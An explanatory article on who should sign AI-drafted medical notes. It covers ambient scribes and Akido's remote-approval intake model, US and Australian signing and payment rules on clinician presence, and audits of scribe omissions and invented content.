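# Who should sign AI-drafted medical reports: clinician review and presence at the consultation

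## What is an AI-drafted medical report, and when was its signer not there?

An AI-drafted medical report is a clinical document whose first version was written by an AI system, such as a consultation note, a summary of a hospital stay, an operation note or a scan report. It remains a draft until sign-off, when a clinician approves it and it enters the medical record under that clinician's name. The signer is usually the clinician who saw the patient. But when software writes the first version, the text no longer has to depend on the memory of someone who was there, so a doctor who took no part in the consultation can open a note that looks finished and sign it.

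LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?*, a CalMatters article from January 2026, describes how Akido, a Los Angeles company that runs clinics and street medicine teams, already works this way with some homeless patients. An outreach worker interviews the patient with a tablet or laptop running the company's program, Scope AI. The program records and transcribes the conversation and displays further questions based on the patient's answers. It then suggests diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, which go to a doctor somewhere else. Usually the same day, the doctor approves the prescriptions, changes them or, if the case is complicated, arranges to see the patient. Akido demonstrated the program with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. It suggested a diagnosis of chronic bronchitis or COPD (a long-term lung disease), a chest X-ray, a breathing test and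 an inhaler. With a real patient, the doctor approving the inhaler might never have seen her.

### From conversation to draft

Scope AI both steers and records the interview. The more common tool is the ambient scribe, software that listens to an ordinary consultation and drafts the note from it. According to KFF Health News, the patient typically gives permission aloud and a phone records the visit. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes the next steps. Speech recognition software converts the audio into a transcript and labels each stretch by speaker, so that "I stopped taking them" is attributed to the patient and not the doctor. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word, then turns the transcript into a note. Some products also feed it material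 from the patient's existing record. In one comparison the review cites, drafting the note for a 15-minute consultation took about a minute. The clinician reads, edits and approves the draft, and the final text goes into the electronic record, in some products by copy and paste.

The language model selects and reorganises what was said as well as shortening it. Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) shows how scribes differ from older dictation software with the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, talks about a grandchild's football match and then says she has been short of breath. A good scribe puts the two symptoms together and leaves out the football match. Doctors used to decide what belonged in a note, and a reviewer who sees only the finished note cannot tell what the software left out.

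The microphone misses some of what happens in a consultation. In the study *Ambient scribe in general practice*, almost all the GPs said that the tool did not summarise the physical examination correctly, and they typed that part themselves. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, said in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that scribes also leave out hesitation and body language, which doctors notice but patients do not say aloud. A clinician who was at the consultation can add these details at review.

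Other drafts are based on text already in the patient's chart, such as earlier notes, and involve no recording. Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening* describes a tool that condenses clinicians' notes, so that a doctor can see what the urologist and the neurologist have each been treating without opening every part of the chart. Discharge summaries can be drafted the same way. These drafts are in one respect easier for an outsider to check, because anyone with access can still read the chart. But mistakes and omissions in the chart can carry over into the draft. If nobody wrote down why a drug was stopped, for example, the model has no record of the reason to draw on.

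### Omissions, invented content and automation bias

Drafts go wrong in two main ways. An omission is something established in the consultation that the draft leaves out. Invented content, often called hallucination, is a statement in the draft that nothing in the consultation supports. Invention can be hard to distinguish from misreading. One of Andrews's patients said she supposed she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. Her remark prompted the statement but did not support it. A reader who did not know the patient would have had little reason to doubt it.

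Errors can also enter before the language model drafts the note. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test of speech recognition on dictated orthodontic records in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes. A note drafted from that transcript could be wrong even if it matched the transcript exactly.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Clinician as editor*, an essay in the *Lancet*, Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024) linked it to how hard it is to resist a note that already seems complete. They argued that clinicians were moving from writing notes to editing them, and that they would have to learn editing as a skill. The clinicians they described, however, had been at the consultation. An absent clinician is one who took no part in the consultation and knows it only from documents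 or recordings, and so has to edit an account of something they did not witness.

### How common the drafts are

About three in ten US physicians were using AI for documentation at the start of 2026. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted from mid-January to early February, 30% of respondents said they used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. Over the same period, the share using it for visit notes, medical charts or billing codes rose from 21% to 28%, and the share using it for chart summaries rose from 12% to 28%. Doximity, an online network for physicians, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation such as ambient scribes, up from 20% the previous April.

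Those figures are probably low by now. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported a November Doximity survey in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI every day, though this included all uses, such as searching the medical literature. Uptake varies a good deal by place. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 70% of physicians use scribes, according to Medical Economics. In Manitoba, Canada, the physicians' association Doctors Manitoba found that about 20% used them routinely, up from 6% two years before.

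All of these surveys count people who use the software rather than signatures, so they can't show how many AI-drafted notes were signed by someone who was not at the consultation.

### What a clinician asserts by signing

A doctor who signs a note may be asserting that the events in it happened, for example that the patient reported chest pain, that someone listened to her lungs, and that someone warned her about a side effect. Only a person who took part can assert this from first-hand knowledge.

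A signer can also attest that the text matches its source, which may be another document or a recording. Anyone with access to both can check this. But a note can match its source and still misstate what happened, as the facemask instruction shows. A careful reader who compared that note with the faulty transcript would find no discrepancy, and the patient would still have the wrong instruction.

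A signer can also take responsibility for the care described, accepting that the diagnosis is reasonable and the prescription safe, and agreeing to answer for both. Doctors can do this without having met the patient, and Akido's remote doctors do it whenever they approve a prescription. But their judgement depends on the reported events being true, and they have to rely on somebody else for that.

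Doctors who wrote their own notes from memory had little reason to separate these assertions, since they had seen the events, composed the text and chosen the treatment themselves. Current descriptions of sign-off still combine them. Medical Economics (2026), in a June commentary on scribes, defined the signature as meaning that a physician "read this, weighed it and stands behind it", which covers reading and responsibility but not whether the physician was there. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a university compliance page on AI scribes, makes the billing clinician responsible for the accuracy of the content, medical necessity and the final attestation. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, cites two Australian bodies that hold clinicians responsible for "true, accurate and complete notes". A signer with only the draft could not confirm that it met any of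 these three requirements.

Clinicians tend to talk about blame. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of online discussions among clinicians, quotes one who warned that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility". This fairly describes how they expect liability to fall, but a signer can be held responsible for a hallucination without having been able to recognise it. Nor does a signature prove that anyone read the text. Medical Economics reported that UCSF uses scribes but has no technical mechanism to ensure that a physician has read a note before signing it.

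### Degrees of presence

How much a signer can honestly assert depends on what they can check the draft against. A present clinician took part in the consultation or procedure, either in the room or live by telephone or video. An absent clinician may have a source record (a recording, transcript, video or set of images) to check the draft against, or may have only the draft.

| Where the signer was | What the signer can compare the draft with | What the signer cannot check |
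|---|---|---|
| In the room | Memory of what he or she saw, heard and felt | Whatever he or she has forgotten by the time of review |
| Live, by video or telephone | Memory of what the connection carried, including answers to his or her own questions | Anything that needed touch and, on the telephone, sight |
| Absent, with a source record | The recording, transcript, video or images | Anything the record did not capture |
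| Absent, with the draft alone | The draft's own consistency and the rest of the chart | Whether the consultation went as described |

Which of these positions is better depends on what the signer needs to check. A recording can be better than presence for checking exact wording, because memory fades. A doctor who reviews a morning's drafts in the evening may be less sure of a dose than a colleague who was absent but can replay the conversation. A recording is usually not better for assessing a tender abdomen or noticing that a patient hesitated before saying she felt safe at home. A clinician who took part live could also ask another question while the patient was still there, which no recording allows.

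The source record may also be missing. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in whether they keep audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion reduces the privacy risk of storing recorded consultations, but it can leave a clinician who wasn't at the consultation with only the draft. A transcript without its audio is only a partial check, because software wrote the transcript too.

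### How an absent clinician comes to sign

Supervision is the most familiar reason why a signer may not have been at the consultation. A trainee or assistant sees the patient, and a senior clinician countersigns, adding a second signature to an entry someone else wrote. The supervisor may have seen the patient briefly, discussed the case by telephone or done neither. Doctors Manitoba groups these entries with AI drafts when it reminds members to double-check chart notes "first drafted by an AI Scribe or by a learner or assistant". When an AI scribe drafts the entry, the trainee edits it, and two people may sign a text that neither of them wrote. The supervisor can still ask the trainee, who was at the consultation, what happened.

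A colleague may also sign for an author who has gone off shift or is busy elsewhere. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten first-year doctors who had tried an AI scribe on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. One suggested that a single intern could check and print the AI notes so that the others could get on with urgent jobs "without worrying about writing 15 notes from the round". Another pointed out that the team splits up to see patients on different wards, and that a doctor who had missed one part could log in and read what was said there. Together, these ideas could easily lead to an intern approving notes about patients whom only a colleague had seen, though neither doctor proposed this. The interviews covered reactions to a simulation, not real practice, but they show why the arrangement would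 appeal to junior doctors, some of whom described writing their notes hours after the round.

Doctors who sign discharge summaries have routinely been absent for part of the patient's stay. A hospital stay runs over several shifts and involves many people, so whoever writes the summary was present for some of it and knows the rest from the chart. At the hospital where Bracken and colleagues worked, first-year doctors write all the discharge summaries, and one said that a complex summary could take more than 30 minutes, with three or four patients to discharge in a day. Before AI, the doctor had to read through the notes to write the summary, and learned about the missed days by doing so. A chart-based AI draft removes the need for that reading.

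A reviewer who was absent can face what Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, call oversight asymmetry, in which someone has the duty to verify an AI output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly. They took the discharge of newborn babies as their test case because the important information is spread across records, several professions, bedside observation and the family. They have little evidence about AI itself, since only four of the 64 Reddit threads they analysed anchored the findings on AI documentation, and they did not observe AI at work in a neonatal unit. Some contributors did describe having to reconstruct clinical reasoning that was missing from AI-drafted text, which is hard to do for a part of the stay that one did not see. The idea is also useful because it treats absence as a matter of degree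 and circumstance. A reviewer who has the full chart, an hour to spare and a colleague to phone may be well placed to check a summary of days that he or she missed.

Unlike in these cases, the doctor who approves an AI-led intake may have no clinician to telephone. LAist describes Akido's interviewers as outreach workers without medical training, while Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* describes them as trained medical assistants or community health workers and reports that one clinician can oversee a whole team of them. In either case, the approving doctor is the only physician who judges the case, and does so after the conversation has ended. *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026) reported in July that the company was extending the software across 100 clinics, virtual care and field services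 with a million patients. That figure is the company's own and includes visits where a physician is present and uses the software for a head start.

Brett Feldman, who directs the street medicine programme at the University of Southern California, doubts that remote approval can work for homeless patients. He told CalMatters about a man with scabies, which he would normally have treated with a shampoo or body wash. The man had no access to a shower, so Feldman chose tablets, and then had to decide whether to hand over the second dose, due a week later, or try to find him again. Feldman thinks neither the AI nor a doctor who had not met the patient and seen where he lived could have made that decision. Part of his objection can be met, since an outreach worker can see that there is no shower, and a program can prompt for this once somebody has thought of the question. It is harder to catch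 details that nobody thought to ask about, because they reach a remote doctor only if the worker happens to mention them.

Akido replies that its software improves access to care. Its head of safety net programmes, Karthik Murali, said that each street medicine doctor could handle about 200 patients before the software and now handles close to 350. For some of the additional patients, the alternative to an absent doctor may be no doctor. But each doctor is now responsible for more patients and has less time to visit those whose drafts look doubtful.

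## Do existing rules require the signer to have been present?

US hospital rules require the person who signs an entry in the medical record to be responsible for the patient's care, but not to have been with the patient. However, when a trainee sees the patient, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, generally pays the supervising doctor's fee only if that doctor was there for the main part of the visit. In Australia, a doctors' insurer and a state body that helps regulate health professionals both hold the clinician who conducted the consultation responsible for the AI-drafted note.

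Most of the wording in US rules predates ambient scribes. Officials wrote it with trainees, dictated reports and human scribes in mind, so hospitals now have to work out how it applies to software-drafted text.

### Entries and orders in US hospitals

The central rule is 42 CFR 482.24, a US federal regulation. It is one of the conditions of participation, the standards that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires hospitals to meet to take part in Medicare. Every entry in a patient's record must be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated, which means that someone signs the entry and vouches for it. Under paragraph (c)(1), the signer must be the person responsible for "providing or evaluating the service provided", in line with the hospital's own policies.

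A clinician who provides a service is normally present for it, but one who evaluates it need not be. The signer evaluates the service, not the patient, so the phrase can cover a senior doctor who reviews a trainee's work the next morning without seeing the patient. The section does not define "evaluating" or mention being in the room.

The wording still excludes some absent clinicians, such as a colleague who is only helping to clear a backlog of drafts, because the signer must be responsible for the particular service. If one intern in a US hospital signed the notes for a whole ward round, including patients whom only another doctor had seen, the hospital would have to explain what made that intern responsible for evaluating those patients' care. A hospital can also adopt a stricter policy of accepting signatures only from clinicians who were present.

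Paragraph (c)(2) covers orders for drugs, tests or treatment. The practitioner who gave an order can authenticate it, and so can another practitioner responsible for the patient's care, if state law and the hospital's policies and bylaws permit this. This usually happens when a doctor gives an order by telephone and then goes off duty for the weekend. According to the manual for hospital inspectors, quoted by the law firm Horty Springer (2014), anyone who signs a colleague's verbal order assumes responsibility for it as "complete, accurate and final". Inspectors also expect every practitioner responsible for a patient to know the patient's hospital course, plan of care and current condition.

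This permission should not be read as covering notes. AI drafts often combine the history with the plan, so a colleague who missed the consultation might be able to authenticate the prescription but have little basis for vouching for the draft's account of the conversation.

The rule applies only to hospitals, so it would not cover a street medicine team like those described earlier unless a hospital ran it. For other teams, state law, professional standards and the payer's terms govern the remote doctor's signature.

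### What inspectors accept as a signature

CMS's *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009) sets out how inspectors should apply paragraph (c)(1). A hospital must have a method that requires each author to take a specific action to verify that the entry is their own, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate.

A supervisor who was absent from the consultation can easily confirm responsibility for an entry, but confirming its accuracy is harder. CMS did not specify what the signer should compare the entry with, and a supervisor who has only the draft and the chart has a weak basis for verifying, for example, that a patient denied chest pain.

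CMS also ruled out what it calls auto-authentication, in which a practitioner signs an entry that he or she cannot review, for example because it has not been transcribed yet or the electronic system cannot display it. A hospital also cannot treat an entry as authenticated just because the practitioner did not object to it within a set period. A scribe product that filed every draft after 48 hours unless the doctor intervened would break this guidance, whether or not the doctor had been at the consultation. A system that let doctors approve the day's notes before the software had written them would also break it.

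On the ordinary reading, CMS's guidance allows a clinician who was absent from the consultation to sign the note, but leaves open how he or she should verify the content. Both of CMS's examples concern text that the signer cannot see, whereas an absent clinician can see the text. The requirement to verify accuracy gives some support to extending the ban to all absent clinicians, on the argument that nobody can really review a note about a conversation they did not hear.

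Clicking "sign" is also a specific action when the clinician was present, even if they click two seconds after opening the draft. CMS requires the practitioner to date and time the signature separately from the document, so inspectors can check that the entry existed before it was signed. They cannot tell from the time alone whether the signer read every line.

The guidance already covers some machine-produced documents. An electrocardiogram printout, which records the heart's electrical activity, may show when the test took place but not when a practitioner reviewed it. In that case, the practitioner must sign, date and time the printout, or acknowledge the review in another signed document. An AI-drafted note raises the same problem, because the time the software finished writing doesn't show when, or whether, a clinician checked the note.

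CMS also bars practitioners from handing over their signature stamps or authentication codes, so a colleague who signs must use their own name. Anyone reading the record later can then see who signed and ask whether that person was at the consultation. Where state law or hospital policy requires a supervisor to countersign entries by trainees or non-physicians, the hospital's medical staff rules must set out the process. CMS does not itself require the supervisor to have seen the patient, so the hospital must decide whether to require it.

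This wording appears to be current. It was still in the inspectors' manual after a revision in December 2013. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), issued in March, lists dozens of changed sections, including some on what a medical record must contain, but not the section on authentication. CMS states that material it did not mark as revised "remains unchanged". But the guidance has less authority than the regulation it explains. The US health department posts CMS documents in a public repository with a disclaimer that the contents generally "lack the force and effect of law".

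None of these provisions ensures that a signer's memory is fresh. The regulation gives hospitals up to 30 days after discharge to complete a patient's record. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, sets no deadline for authentication. According to *Medical Record*, its page of advice on timing, each organisation sets its own deadline within the law. So a doctor who was at the bedside could sign a draft weeks later and still comply with the rules.

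### Human scribes as the nearest precedent

A similar question arose earlier with human scribes, who write the note while the clinician treats the patient and then signs it. The Joint Commission's *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes*, first published in 2018 and reviewed in 2022, neither supports nor prohibits the use of scribes. It advises each organisation to write a policy on what scribes may enter and what the physician must review. It also advises that scribes should not work under the physician's log-in, and that those not authorised to submit orders should leave them pending until certified or licensed staff have verified them.

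The Joint Commission visited two organisations and reviewed the literature before issuing this advice. One risk it identified was that clinicians would not verify what the scribe had entered, so the risk predates AI. But the guidance defines a scribe as a person, with a job description, training in medical terminology and periodic checks of competence. A hospital can apply the parts about review and log-ins to software, but would need a substitute for the parts about training.

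Medicare requires only the treating clinician to sign a note written by a scribe. The *Scribe FAQ* from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), last updated in April 2021, quotes the rule CMS adopted in 2017. By signing, the treating clinician affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided". In a fact sheet issued with the rule, CMS told clinicians that this applies regardless of who writes the entry, and that the signature covers "the care you provided or ordered".

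Those words fit an ambient scribe in an ordinary consultation quite well, since the doctor provides the care, the software writes the note, and the doctor signs it. They fit an absent clinician only because they include the word "ordered". A remote doctor who approves an inhaler has ordered it and can affirm that the note documents the order, even though he or she did not take the history that led to it.

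The private contractors that process Medicare claims have used wording that makes presence more explicit. In the versions that ACEP collected, National Government Services expected the physician to confirm that the note accurately recorded "both his/her words and actions during that visit", which a physician who was not there could not honestly do. CGS, another contractor, described the scribe as a "living recorder" who documents the physician's words and actions in real time, and called any other method inappropriate.

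ACEP also reported that payers were uneasy about trainees and nurse practitioners acting as scribes. Because these scribes can assess patients themselves, a reader of the note cannot easily separate their judgement from the doctor's. The same worry applies to AI tools that suggest diagnoses. A program that only transcribes and summarises is close to CGS's living recorder, but Akido's Scope AI does much more than that.

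Payment reviewers also care about who wrote the entry. *Authentication of Medical Record Documentation*, a 2024 compliance article for cancer centres, quotes Medicare's manual for claims reviewers as requiring services to be "authenticated by the author". If a signature is missing or illegible, the provider can often fix the problem with an attestation, a separate signed statement about the entry. CGS Medicare (2025) accepts attestations of any date for all documentation except orders, but only from the record's author.

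The treating clinician is the natural choice as author of an AI-drafted note, because Medicare does not regard a scribe as a provider of care. A colleague who was absent from the consultation could not make the Medicare claim valid by signing an attestation. Clinics therefore have a practical reason to have the treating doctor sign before going on leave, even where a hospital's record-keeping policy would accept someone else's signature.

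### Presence as a condition of payment

The clearest presence requirement in US rules concerns teaching hospitals, where residents (doctors in specialist training) help care for a teaching physician's patients. Under 42 CFR 415.172, as published on FindLaw, Medicare pays the teaching physician's fee only if he or she was present "during the key portion" of the service.

Which portion counts as key depends on the service. At an ordinary visit, it is the portion that determines the level of service billed. In surgery and other complex or high-risk procedures, the teaching physician must be present for all the critical portions and immediately available throughout, but need not be present while the team opens and closes the surgical field. In endoscopy, which examines the inside of the body through a camera or scope, the teaching physician must be present for the entire viewing. So even this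 rule often lets doctors bill for a service they witnessed only in part.

The medical record must also document that the teaching physician was present. An AI scribe could write that statement itself, perhaps because an earlier note contained one, and the teaching physician would then be asked to approve it. Even a signer who was absent can check this statement from memory, which is true of few others in the note.

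The rule has become stricter about video. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Medicare let teaching physicians be present through a live audio and video link, and it repeatedly extended that permission. According to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary CY 2026*, the broad permission ends in 2026, and virtual presence is permanently allowed only for three-way telehealth visits, in which the patient, the resident and the teaching physician are all in separate places. CMS had not originally proposed to keep this exception but added it after public comments showed how thoroughly clinics had integrated the arrangement into their work. The policy applies in both rural and urban areas, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes increased pay rates for physicians in 2026*.

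A teaching physician who joins by video while the resident and the patient are in the same room therefore generally does not qualify. The regulation makes an exception for training sites outside metropolitan areas, where it allows live video. Some services require the teaching physician in person regardless. The AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, lists surgical, endoscopic, interventional and other complex procedures, along with anaesthesia.

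All these versions of virtual presence are live. A teaching physician who watched a full recording that evening might know more about the visit than one who came in for ten minutes at the key moment, but only the doctor who came in would meet the general test for payment. Psychiatry has a more flexible rule. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a teaching psychiatrist can meet the presence requirement by observing the session through a one-way mirror or video equipment. The psychiatrist must still observe the service, so reading a transcript would not be enough.

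### When Medicare pays without presence

Medicare does pay for some visits that the teaching physician did not attend. For lower and mid-level visits in certain outpatient centres, 42 CFR 415.174 lets a resident see the patient alone and the teaching physician bill for it. The conditions, as the eCFR gives them, are demanding:

- The resident has completed more than six months of an approved training programme.
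- The teaching physician directs no more than four residents at a time, has no other duties then, and is close enough to be immediately available.
- The teaching physician takes on management responsibility for the patients and ensures that the services are appropriate.
- During or immediately after each visit, the teaching physician reviews the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatments with the resident.
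- The record documents how far the teaching physician took part in the review.

This teaching-physician arrangement is the closest thing in the US payment rules to a detailed scheme for an absent clinician. The teaching physician relies on the written note and on a conversation with someone who examined the patient, held while that person still remembers the visit and often while the patient is still in the building.

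Remote approval of an AI-led intake lacks most of these safeguards. For example, the person who met Akido's patient is not a doctor in training. The exception does not limit a doctor's total number of patients, so Akido's large caseloads do not by themselves break a comparable limit. A comparison would require knowing how many interviews are going on at once for each doctor and how often the doctor speaks to the interviewer.

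Other payment rules depend on the work done and do not mention presence. When a physician and a nurse practitioner or similar professional share a hospital visit, the one who performed the "substantive portion" bills for it and must sign and date the record. The eCFR defines that portion as more than half of the total time or a substantive part of the medical decision making, except in critical care, where only time counts. For scans in teaching hospitals, Medicare pays for an interpretation that a physician other than a resident has "performed or reviewed". The reviewer can look at the images, so presence during the scan matters much less.

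### Why a valid record may not support a bill

Suppose a resident sees a hospital inpatient, an ambient scribe drafts the note, and the resident corrects and signs it. A senior doctor reads the note at home that evening and countersigns it. If the hospital's policies allow this, the entry can satisfy 42 CFR 482.24, because the resident provided the service and the senior doctor evaluated it. Medicare would still not pay the senior doctor's fee for the visit, because the senior doctor was absent for the key portion.

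The two sets of rules have different purposes. Medicare already pays for residents' work in teaching hospitals through its payments to the hospital. A separate fee for the teaching physician makes sense only if that physician took part, and being present is evidence that they did. CMS did not base the presence requirement on measurements of whether doctors who were present catch more errors in notes, so the requirement is weak evidence that they do. It does show that a hospital can require proof of presence for a large class of visits, since teaching hospitals already have to document it.

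A compliance department might conclude that an absent clinician may sign AI drafts because the hospital rule permits it, and then find that the claims based on those drafts fail. Or it might treat the payment rule as a general ban and stop a senior doctor from reviewing notes that nobody intended to bill under that doctor's name.

### Australian advice on AI scribes

Australian bodies have written advice specifically about AI scribes for the clinician in the consultation. The Health Professional Councils Authority (HPCA), which supports the councils that regulate health practitioners in New South Wales, published *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* in 2025. The document states, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records," and says practitioners must review the output for accuracy, completeness and invented content every time, however reliable the product has seemed.

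The HPCA suggests that practitioners ask whether the record accurately reflects the consultation, and that they adjust their schedules to leave time for checking. The advice neither prohibits review by someone who was not at the consultation nor gives such a reviewer a role, and a colleague's check may not relieve the treating practitioner of the duty to check the draft.

MDA National, an Australian insurer that covers doctors against legal claims, gives its members more direct guidance. In *Lost in ‘transcription’*, which is current to July, McDonald (2026) places medico-legal responsibility for the notes with "the clinician who conducted that consultation". Once the notes enter the patient's record, they count as reviewed and approved by that clinician, even if the clinician never looked at them.

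McDonald illustrates this with a patient called Anna, who attends a check-up eight weeks after knee surgery and mentions calf pain as she is leaving. The doctor examines her, finds that the calf is swollen and more than 3.5 cm larger than the other, and correctly treats a probable blood clot. The AI scribe's note is mostly sound, but it lists the measurement both as an examination finding and as something Anna reported, which she had not. The doctor had measured her leg and so was in the best position to notice the error, but did not check, and discovers it only after Anna complains to the national regulator.

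This need not conflict with the US guidance, under which a note that nobody acted on does not count as authenticated, because the two have different purposes. CMS tells inspectors how to judge whether a hospital's system for signing records is good enough, while McDonald warns doctors what an investigator is likely to hold them to if that system lets an unread note through. An unread draft could therefore fail to count as authenticated and still be held against the doctor. McDonald's article is general advice from an insurer that does not bind a court or a regulator, and it leaves open how blame would fall on an absent signer.

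The insurer's formula also depends on a clinician having conducted the consultation. In a supervised clinic that is the trainee, and on a divided ward round it is whichever doctor spoke to the patient. In an AI-led intake like Akido's, no clinician conducted the consultation in the usual sense, so advice written for doctors who record their own consultations does not settle whose notes they are.

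| Rule or advice | Who may sign, or who is responsible | Must that person have been present? |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital entries, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(1) | The person responsible for providing or evaluating the service | No, unless hospital policy requires it |
| US hospital orders, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(2) | Whoever gave the order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient where state law and hospital policy allow | No |
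| Joint Commission advice on human scribes | The physician or other licensed practitioner, under the organisation's own review policy | Not specified |
| Medicare rule on human scribes | The treating clinician | Not specified, but the signature covers care the signer "provided or ordered" |
| Teaching-physician payment rule, 42 CFR 415.172 | The teaching physician who bills for the service | Yes, for the key or critical portions; live video counts only in limited cases |
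| Outpatient exception, 42 CFR 415.174 | The teaching physician, after reviewing the visit with the resident | No, but he or she must be immediately available |
| Shared hospital visits, 42 CFR 415.140 | Whoever performed the substantive portion | Not specified |
| HPCA advice, New South Wales | The practitioner who used the scribe in the consultation | Yes in practice, since the advice addresses only that practitioner |
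| MDA National advice, Australia | The clinician who conducted the consultation | Yes, by definition |

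## Which errors in an AI draft can only be seen by someone who was there?

Only a clinician who was there can catch an error about something no recording captured, such as a swelling the doctor felt but did not mention aloud. An absent clinician with a full transcript could in principle catch most other errors, though finding some of them would mean reading the whole transcript. With only the draft and the chart, an absent clinician can catch little beyond statements that are implausible or that contradict the chart or the rest of the note.

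That answer is partly inference, because the main audits of AI scribes count the errors in drafts but do not test which reviewers would notice them.

### What three commercial scribes got wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, called A, B and C. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were recordings of UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats, which brought the total number of notes to 565.

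AI models did most of the checking. One model compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 suspected errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies then read each of these with the full note and transcript, and were told to reject it if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 findings, about one in ten of those the first model had kept.

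Those findings appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Several passes often caught the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 separate errors.

Some of these errors might not occur in a clinic. The scribes had no patient records, and they sometimes invented a patient's name or sex. One note named a patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. Scribes B and C also turned words like "yesterday" into calendar dates. When Fox and colleagues excluded the invented identities and dates but kept every note in the count, 24.8% still had at least one verified failure. They warn against reading this as the rate for a scribe connected to patient records. Access to a record might not prevent all the identity and date errors, and it might prevent errors of other kinds.

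The largest group of findings, 111, concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Scribe A repeatedly omitted diagnoses the doctor had stated aloud. Scribes B and C described physical examinations in ten consultations where the transcript shows none took place. All three recorded planned tests as already done, including an ECG that reception still had to arrange.

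Scribes B and C worked from audio, but Scribe A worked from the transcript, so its errors arose when the software wrote the note and not from mishearing. At least one failure appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of B's and 42.3% of C's. The team declined to rank the products, partly because the products were given the consultations in different forms.

The authors build commercial AI evaluation tools but used none of them in the audit. They had no clinician-written notes of the same consultations, so the census can't show whether the scribes did worse than doctors would have.

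### How the count depends on the standard

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their instructions had shaped the result. They used the stricter of the two checking models to reassess 1,295 suspected errors from 115 of the notes, changing only the instruction.

The model was originally instructed to reject a suspected error if doing so was at all defensible, and to reject it when in doubt. The new instruction was to apply the standard an informal reviewer would use before signing, and to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. With the new instruction, the share of suspected errors upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

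Neither figure is the true error rate. Under the strict instruction, the panel rejected complaints about anything that someone could defend as a fair inference, a normal convention or too trivial to matter. For example, it upheld only 4.3% of the sampled complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. The strict count suits a hospital that wants to know how often drafts contain a clear error. The lenient standard is closer to the job of a clinician who has to vouch for a note's accuracy, and by that standard almost every draft needs some correction.

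Two clinicians checked samples of the suspected errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors in the sample, and a clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 that she saw. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. The panel had rated these errors important before rejecting them. The strict count therefore probably leaves out real errors, though the two clinicians may have been inclined to agree, since together they rejected only one of 46 items.

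### Two audits with human reviewers

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A trainee doctor and a researcher playing the patient read each script aloud with one of two commercial AI scribes running, and the trainee then checked the draft for errors. The trainees found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

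These reviewers had just spoken the doctor's lines, so their memory of the conversation was about as fresh as that of a clinician who had been present. But they had not examined a patient or made any of the decisions, and the study did not measure how many errors they missed.

In the Fox census, omissions were only 23.1% of the verified findings. The method probably explains much of why that share is so low. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A model can check whether a dose appears in the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement, and the panel rejected any debatable finding. It also counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in a section where nobody would look for it. Counted by note, the omission rate was 15.4%, close to the 18% that physicians reported for their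 own drafts in a UC Davis pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

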